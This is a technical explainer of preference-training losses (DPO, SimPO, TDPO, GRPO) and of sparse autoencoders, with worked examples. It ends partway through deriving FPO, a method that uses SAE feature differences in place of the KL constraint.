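# Sparse Autoencoder Features as a Compact Training Signal for Language Model Alignment

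## What does alignment training compute, and which parts are costly?

Developers use alignment training to adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that its responses fit what people want. In the most common methods, people mark which of two responses they prefer, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the preferred kind while keeping it close to its earlier state. Parts of this process are expensive, and since 2024 researchers have tried to make them cheaper or more precise with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a language model's internal state as a short list of active features. To judge what such a list could replace, we need to know what the common methods compute, starting with how a language model calculates a probability.

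### From a token to a probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer computes a result from the current vector and information from earlier positions, then adds that result to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is called an activation.

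Take the text "The capital of France is". At the last position the residual stream starts out as a vector for the word "is" and little else. Layer by layer it picks up information from the words before, until the final activation carries what the model needs to predict the next token. The model then multiplies this activation by a matrix with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The result is a list of scores, the output logits, one per possible next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

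$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$, $v$ is a candidate token for that position, and $z_v$ is its logit. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probability of a single token depends on every logit.

The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In a language model the actions are tokens. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

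$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. This sum contains one term per position, for the token that actually stands there. The probabilities of all the other tokens drop out.

### Rewards, and a leash on the policy

The raw material of preference training is a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these triples to train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top, which gives a response a single score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response to the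 other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives the recorded human choices as high a probability as possible.

Next comes the language model itself. Developers keep two copies. One is the policy $\pi_\theta$, whose parameters $\theta$ change during training. The other is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage. The policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference:

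$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over prompts and over responses that the policy writes. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the leash. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

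$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for keeping the policy close to the model it started from. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that drifts too far can get high scores for poor responses. Second, without the constraint, the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

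### Three losses: DPO, SimPO and TDPO

Rafailov and colleagues also found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model reweighted by the reward. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

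where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that nobody can afford to compute, since it sums over all possible responses. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. So $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

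$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big]$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it measures how much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The loss falls as $\rho$ for the chosen response increases relative to $\rho$ for the rejected one. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting, which only raised the likelihood of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, made the model produce meaningless repetition.

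Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model altogether. Their objection to DPO was partly the cost and partly a mismatch. DPO rewards a ratio of two models' probabilities, but at the time of use only one model writes, and it favours text with a high average log-probability per token. After DPO training the two measures disagreed on a large share of the training pairs. SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability itself as the reward:

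$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

In this loss, $\beta$ only scales the reward, because there is no KL penalty for it to weight. Dividing by the length $|y|$ keeps the policy from gaining reward through length alone. The constant $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's.

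Researchers disagree about whether dropping the reference model does harm. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, SimPO beat DPO on chat benchmarks and the policy stayed reasonably close to its starting point, which they attribute to a small learning rate and varied data. They concede that a policy trained without explicit regularisation could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, say that dropping the reference model makes training unstable, but they rely on earlier work for this claim, and their own method competes with SimPO.

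Token-level direct preference optimisation (TDPO) goes the other way and tightens the leash. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that under DPO the policy drifts from the reference model much faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. DPO contains no term that controls this drift position by position. They defined one, the sequential KL divergence, which adds up the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions along a given response:

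$$D_{\text{SeqKL}}(x, y; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The dot stands for every token in the vocabulary. The two models appear in the opposite order from the RLHF objective, so the average is over the reference model's distribution. This penalises the policy for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model, which tends to preserve variety.

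The term is more than an add-on. Zeng and colleagues repeat the DPO derivation for single tokens, where the normalising constant depends on the text so far. That text differs between the two responses, so the constant no longer cancels. They get rid of it by working with the advantage of a token: how much better it is than the average token that the reference model would have written at the same place. Subtracting that average removes the constant and leaves a KL divergence behind at each position. The result is the first version of their loss, with $u$ the same expression as in DPO, and with $K_w$ and $K_l$ short for the sequential KL divergence on the chosen and on the rejected response:

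$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u - \delta)\big], \qquad \delta = \beta\,(K_l - K_w)$$

Making $\delta$ small restrains the policy on the rejected response. It also has an unwelcome side effect, because the term for the chosen response carries the opposite sign and training pushes that divergence up. A second version repairs this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_2} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u - \alpha\,\delta_2)\big], \qquad \delta_2 = \beta\,\big(K_l - \text{sg}(K_w)\big)$$

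The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ lets the loss use the divergence on the chosen response as a reference value without training the policy to change it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the whole term. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, which used models that are small by current standards, the second version controlled the drift better than DPO and produced more varied text.

### What each loss needs from the two models

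DPO and SimPO use the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. The softmax needs all the logits at each position, but the reference model's other values can be discarded once the written token's probability is known. The code that Rafailov and colleagues published for DPO therefore takes only one number per response from each model. Yin and colleagues rearrange the loss so that the reference model contributes only one number per pair, the margin $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. This margin takes the place of SimPO's constant $\gamma$ but differs from pair to pair.

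TDPO cannot use the same shortcut, because the KL divergence at each position is computed over every token that could appear there. The program therefore needs both models' complete distributions together, at every position of both responses. Zeng and colleagues' code takes these distributions as input.

A method can work token by token without this much computation. *Se-DPO* (2026), a later variant of DPO, varies the strength of the penalty between positions but computes the penalty from the log-ratio of the written token alone. The RLHF objective also needs only written tokens. Its KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it from responses sampled from the policy. TDPO instead averages over the reference model's choices, while the tokens in its dataset are fixed.

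### Learning from groups of responses

DPO, SimPO and TDPO learn from a stored set of pairs. In reinforcement learning the policy writes fresh responses, called rollouts, during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each question and gives each rollout $i$ one score $r_i$, from a reward model or from an automatic check of the final answer. It then compares each score with the rest of the group:

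$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

This is the advantage of the rollout, and every token in the rollout receives the same value. Training makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely, with a cap on how much a single update can gain from changing a probability. The standard version also includes a KL penalty against the reference model, although some versions, such as the one in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit it. Using the group average saves a good deal of memory because it replaces the critic, a second network that older methods train to estimate advantages. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a shared advantage gives no way to credit one step of a solution over another, and that a group whose rollouts all earn the same score provides no signal.

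### Three costs

The reference model is as large as the policy, takes up memory, and has to process every response for which the loss uses it. DPO can avoid much of this because its responses are fixed and the reference model is frozen. The log-probabilities never change, so developers can compute them once before training and store them, which is called an offline reference. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would need no more memory than SimPO if the reference model's forward passes were run separately from the policy's training, but they note that this was not standard practice. GRPO with a KL penalty can't compute the log-probabilities in advance, because the policy generates its rollouts during training and each one needs a new pass through the reference model.

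TDPO and related methods also compare full vocabulary distributions, which takes additional computing resources. For each response, they need a table of probabilities from each model, with as many entries as the vocabulary size times the number of tokens. An offline reference helps much less here than in DPO, because developers would have to store a whole table for every response instead of a single number. Yin and colleagues try to reduce this burden by comparing a small set of sparse features instead of the distributions.

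Judging responses adds a third large model. A reward model is normally itself a language model, and many developers now use a general-purpose model as the judge, with written instructions on what counts as a good response. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes both arrangements, as well as an alternative for mathematics and programming that takes much less compute, in which a program compares the answer with the known one or runs tests on the code. Helpfulness, honesty and tone can't be checked this way, so the judge has to process every rollout, and GRPO produces a group of rollouts for each question.

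## How does a sparse autoencoder turn an activation into a few features?

Comparing features instead of full vocabulary distributions makes sense only if a handful of features can represent an activation. An activation may contain a few thousand numbers, which are poor units of comparison because most have no stable meaning individually.

### More concepts than dimensions

A neuron is one entry in one of a network's internal vectors. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes it hard to infer anything about a particular concept from a neuron's value.

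The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the concept is strongly present when the activation extends far in that direction. A space with 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles, so a network can store more concepts than the space has dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this effect in small artificial networks.

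The overlap causes interference. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). A concept present at strength 1 then also looks like the other concept at strength 0.1. This interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once, and most concepts are absent from most tokens. But each neuron contributes to many directions, so it responds to unrelated concepts.

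If this picture is right, the task is to find the directions and work out which few of them make up a given activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is the same mathematical problem as classical sparse coding, which researchers had applied to images and sound long before.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $h$ with $n$ numbers and produces a code $f$ with $m$ numbers, one per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

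$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. Multiplying a feature's row by the activation measures how strongly that feature is present. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets, and the function $\phi$ sets most results to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a weighted sum of these directions.

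The number of features $m$, the SAE's width, is usually many times larger than $n$. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has activations of 2,304 numbers, and a common SAE for it has 16,384 features, so the code is about seven times longer than the activation. The code is compact only because nearly all its entries are zero. In one published SAE of this width, the average number of active features per token, called L0, is 59. A program can store a code with 59 active features as 59 pairs, each with a feature's index and value, and leave out the zeros.

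To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large amount of ordinary text, collect the activations at one layer and adjust the SAE to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty $S$ on active features, weighted by $\lambda$. The two terms conflict because a code with more active features can reproduce the activation more closely. Training does not specify which concepts the features should represent.

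### One activation by hand

Take an activation with three numbers, $h = (1.6,\ 1.3,\ 1.0)$, and an SAE with five features whose directions are

$$d_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (0,\ 0,\ 1), \quad d_3 = (0.8,\ -0.6,\ 0),$$
$$d_4 = (0,\ 0.6,\ -0.8), \quad d_5 = (-0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$$

All five have length one. Five directions cannot all be at right angles in three dimensions, and some of these overlap a good deal: $d_2$ and $d_5$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, let both offsets be zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. (A real SAE learns the two matrices separately.)

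For the first feature, the encoder computes $0.6 \times 1.6 + 0.8 \times 1.3 + 0 \times 1.0 = 2.0$. The same calculation for all five gives

$$(2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0.5,\ -0.02,\ -0.16)$$

Now let $\phi$ keep the two largest values and set the rest to zero, so that the code is $f = (2.0,\ 1.0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$. The decoder adds up the two active directions:

$$\hat{h} = 2.0\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 0) + (0,\ 0,\ 1.0) = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$$

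The reconstruction error is $h - \hat{h} = (0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0)$. Its squared length is 0.25, compared with 5.25 for the activation, so the code misses about 5% of the activation's squared length. The error here is exactly $0.5\,d_3$, the contribution of the next-strongest feature, which the code left out. Real errors rarely match a single omitted feature, because the features overlap and no small set of them adds up to the activation exactly.

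### Four ways to keep the code sparse

The earliest SAEs for language models used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, in which $S(f)$ is the sum of all the feature values. The penalty uses this sum because it changes smoothly, whereas the number of active features changes in jumps and so gives training no useful gradient.

The drawback is shrinkage, because an L1 penalty reduces every active value, including those that the reconstruction needs. In the example above, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are at right angles, so the penalty lowers the best value for each active feature by $\lambda/2$. Removing the third feature, with its value of 0.5, takes $\lambda = 1$, which also lowers the first two values from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.5 and 0.5. The squared error is then 0.75, three times as large as with the same two features at their original values. An SAE could also reduce the L1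 penalty without using fewer features, by making all its values tiny and its decoder directions longer to compensate. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values for each token, as in the worked example with $k = 2$. This lets developers set L0 exactly, and the active values do not shrink. But every token gets the same number of features, however much information its activation carries.

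*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule by keeping the largest values across a whole batch of activations, $k$ per activation on average. Suppose the batch consists of the activation above and another with a single large value of 1.2 and nothing else above 0.4. With $k = 2$, the method keeps four values, three from the first activation and one from the second. Outside training there may be no batch to compare with, so the SAE applies one fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept in earlier batches. In the paper's tests, the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80 per token, and reconstruction was better than with TopK at the same average number of active features.

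*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. With a threshold of 0.6 for every feature, the example would have the same code as under TopK. The penalty counts the active features directly, which avoids shrinkage but brings back the problem of the missing slope. Training therefore uses straight-through estimators, which supply an approximate slope near the threshold.

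A developer can't set L0 directly in this design and may need several training runs to hit a target. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by penalizing the squared difference between the number of active features and the target.

Bussmann and colleagues compared the two newer designs on Gemma 2 2B and found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried. But when they put the reconstructions back into the language model, JumpReLU's did less damage to the model's predictions, except at the sparsest setting.

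### Dead features and oversized activations

Under TopK, a feature that never ranks among the largest values gets no gradient from the reconstruction term, so it never improves. Researchers call such features dead. The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss, which measures how well the dead features with the highest values (usually up to 512) can reconstruct the error $h - \hat{h}$ on their own. Training adds this to the main loss with a small weight, typically 1/32, so that dead features learn to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

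Papers differ on how long a feature must be inactive to count as dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) sets the limit at 10 million tokens and reports that the auxiliary loss removed almost all dead features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) sets it at 20 batches, or about 160,000 tokens. The auxiliary loss works less well for very sparse codes. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial data, dead features persisted at an L0 of 15 despite this loss. Most of them were occasionally active, but so rarely that the gaps between activations exceeded the time limit.

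A few extremely long activations can also dominate training, because the loss squares the error. An activation ten times longer than normal can count a hundred times as much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, discard the marker at the start of each text and every activation more than ten times longer than a reference value. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also filters out extreme activations, which in two of its models occur mostly at the first token of a text. An SAE trained this way is not trained on such positions, so there is little reason to trust its features there.

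### The open suites

Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use published ones. Google released Gemma Scope in 2024, with more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The model card copied on AlphaNeural's *gemma scope* page lists widths from 16,384 to about a million. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models in December 2025. *Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains 14 groups of TopK SAEs for seven models. Each group covers all the layers of one model at one width and one L0.

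| Suite | Language models | Layers | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters; parts of the 27-billion model | All layers of the two smaller models | 16,384 upwards; about 1 million at a few layers | Several per location, such as 59 or 105 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | All | 16k and 256k | 10 and 100 |
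| Gemma Scope 2, selected layers | The same five models | Four per model | 16k, 64k, 256k and 1 million | 10, 50 and 150 |
| Qwen-Scope, dense models | Five Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 to 27 billion parameters | All | 32k, 64k or 80k (16 times the activation) | 50 and 100 |
| Qwen-Scope, mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters on each token) | Two models, 30 and 35 billion parameters | All | 32k or 128k | 50 at width 32k, 100 at width 128k |

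Users of these suites also have to check which version of the language model an SAE belongs to. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer requests. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs for both versions. They make the instruction-tuned model's SAE by training the base model's SAE further on text that the instruction-tuned model generated in response to real user prompts. A suite by He and colleagues covers three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with widths of 16k and 65k and an L0 of 80 or 160, but they had not yet released the weights when they published in June 2026.

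### Finding and naming features

A trained SAE gives each feature a number but no name. To find the features for a given property, developers can contrast two sets of examples: a positive set $P$ that shows the property and a negative set $N$ that does not. They run both through the language model and the SAE, and for every feature they compute the difference between its average values:

$$\Delta_i = \text{mean}_{P}(f_i) - \text{mean}_{N}(f_i)$$

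The features with the largest differences are the candidates. The method is quick, but it picks up anything that distinguishes the two sets. If the positive examples are also longer or more formal, features for length or formality will rank highly too.

Sometimes a single bad response is enough to find a relevant feature. The Qwen team took an answer in which the model had switched from English to Chinese, ranked the features by strength and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it during generation, the mixing stopped. This is an example of steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation, or subtracting it, as the model generates text. Unlike a comparison of averages, steering shows whether the direction affects what the model writes.

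Automatic description works in the other direction, from the feature to the property. A program collects passages where the feature is active and passages where it is not, and a language model writes a short description of what sets the first group apart. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which passages in a shuffled set activate the feature. McDougall and colleagues evaluate their SAEs this way and find that features active less often tend to be easier to describe. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled all the features of two SAEs with about 32,000 features each. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

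A high score means that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the language model may still not use the feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) with random parameters, and the features still got plausible descriptions with high scores.

### What the features leave out

The simplest limit is the reconstruction error. Researchers usually report it through the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation:

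$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Results vary widely. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained small SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma 2 2B. These explained 54% of the variance at an L0 of 20 and 70% at an L0 of 160. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues reached 89% with 16,384 features and an L0 of 64. Even the better figure leaves a tenth of the variance outside the features, and a comparison of features cannot register anything that happens there. The percentage also doesn't show how much the missing part matters for the model's output, so researchers additionally splice the reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text.

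### Absorption

A feature can also fail to activate on inputs that match its label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this feature absorption and traces it to concepts that form a hierarchy. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for the word "short". When "short" occurs, the activation contains $p + c$. An SAE with one feature for each concept needs two active features to reconstruct this. If the "short" feature instead learns the combined direction $p + c$, the "starts with S" feature can stay off for this word. The reconstruction is equally good and uses one fewer active feature, so training favours this solution.

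They first produced it in a toy setting with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned to switch off the general feature exactly when both were present.

They then found the same pattern in Gemma Scope. One SAE has a feature that looks like a reliable detector of words starting with S, but it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The direction of the "short" feature overlaps only slightly with "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main feature's, but its value is about five times as high, so it contributes a similar amount of the concept. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" component out of that feature, removing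 the rest had no significant effect.

Absorption turned up in every SAE tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. It differs from feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a narrow SAE becomes several finer ones in a wider SAE, such as one for capital L and one for small l. Splitting is fairly harmless because a user can find the parts and combine them, but absorption leaves gaps in a feature that nobody would guess from its label. A developer who penalises a single deception feature, for example, could miss the cases that a more specific feature has absorbed.

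Better training can reduce the problem. Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced 30% of the input tokens with dots while training their SAEs, to break up concepts that tend to occur together. On a scale where 100 means no absorption, this raised the score on Gemma 2 2B from 90.8 to 94.6 at an L0 of 20, but lowered it slightly at an L0 of 80. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two concepts always occur together in the training data, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

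### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's features depend partly on the seed, a number that determines the random values training starts from. The seed would make no difference if SAEs uncovered the one true set of concepts in a model. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. By this measure, two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs for the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses.

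Gerasimov and colleagues report more reassuring results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that about half of the features reappeared in nearly every run and a tenth in almost none. Removing the unstable tenth harmed the reconstruction far less than removing a quarter as many stable features. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests that different seeds divide a shared region in different ways. The two papers do not directly conflict, since they used different models and SAE widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

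Both find that SAEs with an L1 penalty are more stable than TopK ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, an L1 SAE had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about the same L0. With more training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning stable features. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference early on. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features had a close match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and only 29% did at 50 million.

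How much this matters for alignment training depends on how the SAE is used. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains one SAE before reinforcement learning and keeps it frozen, so that all rollouts are compared using the same features. These comparisons only require the SAE to be consistent with itself. The seed matters more when a developer chooses a feature by its description and rewards or penalises it. Paulo and Belrose found features with high-scoring descriptions that had no close counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed.

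## How can feature differences replace the KL constraint in preference training?

TDPO restrains the policy by comparing two full probability distributions at every position of a response. *Direct Preference Optimization Using Sparse Feature-Level Constraints* (Yin, Leong et al., 2024) proposed Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO), which compares sparse features instead. Yin and colleagues presented a revised version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

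An SAE's features rebuild most of the last activation, from which the model computes its logits. If the policy and the reference model have nearly the same features, their activations should therefore be similar, and so should their probabilities. Yin and colleagues prove a version of this claim that holds only under certain conditions.

### One template for four losses

Yin and colleagues build their loss by writing DPO, SimPO and TDPO in a common form:

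$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s - \gamma - \delta)\big]$$

The term $s$ compares the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. The margin $\gamma$ is the lead that the chosen response should have, and $\delta$ is the constraint that keeps the policy near the reference model. The methods differ in how they fill these three places:

| Loss | Log-probability term $s$ | Margin $\gamma$ | Constraint $\delta$ |
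|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Sum over the tokens of each response | From the reference model, different for each pair | None |
| SimPO | Average per token | The same constant for every pair | None |
| TDPO-2 (the second version) | Sum over the tokens | From the reference model | Difference in sequential KL divergence |
| FPO | Average per token | From the reference model, averaged per token | Difference in sparse features |

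FPO therefore combines SimPO's length normalisation with DPO's margin. Let $a(y)$ again be the average log-probability per token under the policy, and $a_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the same quantity under the reference model. Then

$$s = \beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)], \qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}} = \beta\,[a_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - a_{\text{ref}}(y_l)]$$

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of $-1.1$ per token and the rejected one $-1.3$, a lead of 0.2. After some training, the policy gives them $-1.0$ and $-1.5$, a lead of 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log-probability term is 0.05 and the margin is 0.02, so the policy's scaled lead is 0.03 larger than the reference model's. SimPO would compare the same lead of 0.5 with a constant margin, whether or not the chosen response was already more likely per token before training.

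As with DPO, the reference model's part can be computed and stored before training. At the first training step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so $s$ equals $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

FPO's loss has the same form as DPO's, but length normalisation breaks the derivation that ties it to the RLHF objective. In DPO, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both responses. If we divide each reward by the length of its response, this term becomes $\beta \log Z(x)/|y_w|$ for one and $\beta \log Z(x)/|y_l|$ for the other, and these cancel only when the two responses are equally long.

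### From two sets of features to one number

To compute the constraint, the policy and the reference model process the same stored response. At each position, a frozen SAE encodes each model's activation at one chosen layer $\ell$ into a sparse code. Since the text is identical, any difference between the two codes comes from changes training has made to the policy.

The next step pools the codes over the response, so that each feature has one value for the whole text. Let $\bar{c}_{\theta,i}$ be the pooled value of feature $i$ in the policy and $\bar{c}_{\text{ref},i}$ its value in the reference model. FPO takes the $k$ strongest features of each model and forms the union $I_k$ of the two lists. It then adds up the squared differences:

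$$D(y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in I_k}\big(\bar{c}_{\theta,i} - \bar{c}_{\text{ref},i}\big)^2$$

Take $k = 2$ and three features with these pooled values on a rejected response:

| Feature | Reference model | Policy | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The reference model's two strongest features are A and B, and the policy's are A and C. The union contains all three, so

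$$D(y_l) = \frac{0.25 + 4 + 4}{2} = 4.125$$

FPO detects both the policy's new use of C and the decline of B because it compares the union of the two models' strongest features. Comparing only the reference model's strongest features would miss the change in C, and comparing only the policy's would miss the change in B.

Pooling also discards the position of each feature. If a feature has the values 2 and 0 on the first two tokens in the reference model, and 0 and 2 in the policy, the pooled values are equal and $D$ does not reflect the difference. Differences at separate positions cannot cancel in TDPO's sum, because the KL divergence at each position is never negative.

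### The complete loss

FPO puts $D$ where TDPO-2 has the sequential KL divergence:

$$\delta_{\text{FPO}} = \alpha\beta\,\big[D(y_l) - \text{sg}(D(y_w))\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(v)\big], \qquad v = s - \gamma_{\text{ref}} - \delta_{\text{FPO}}$$

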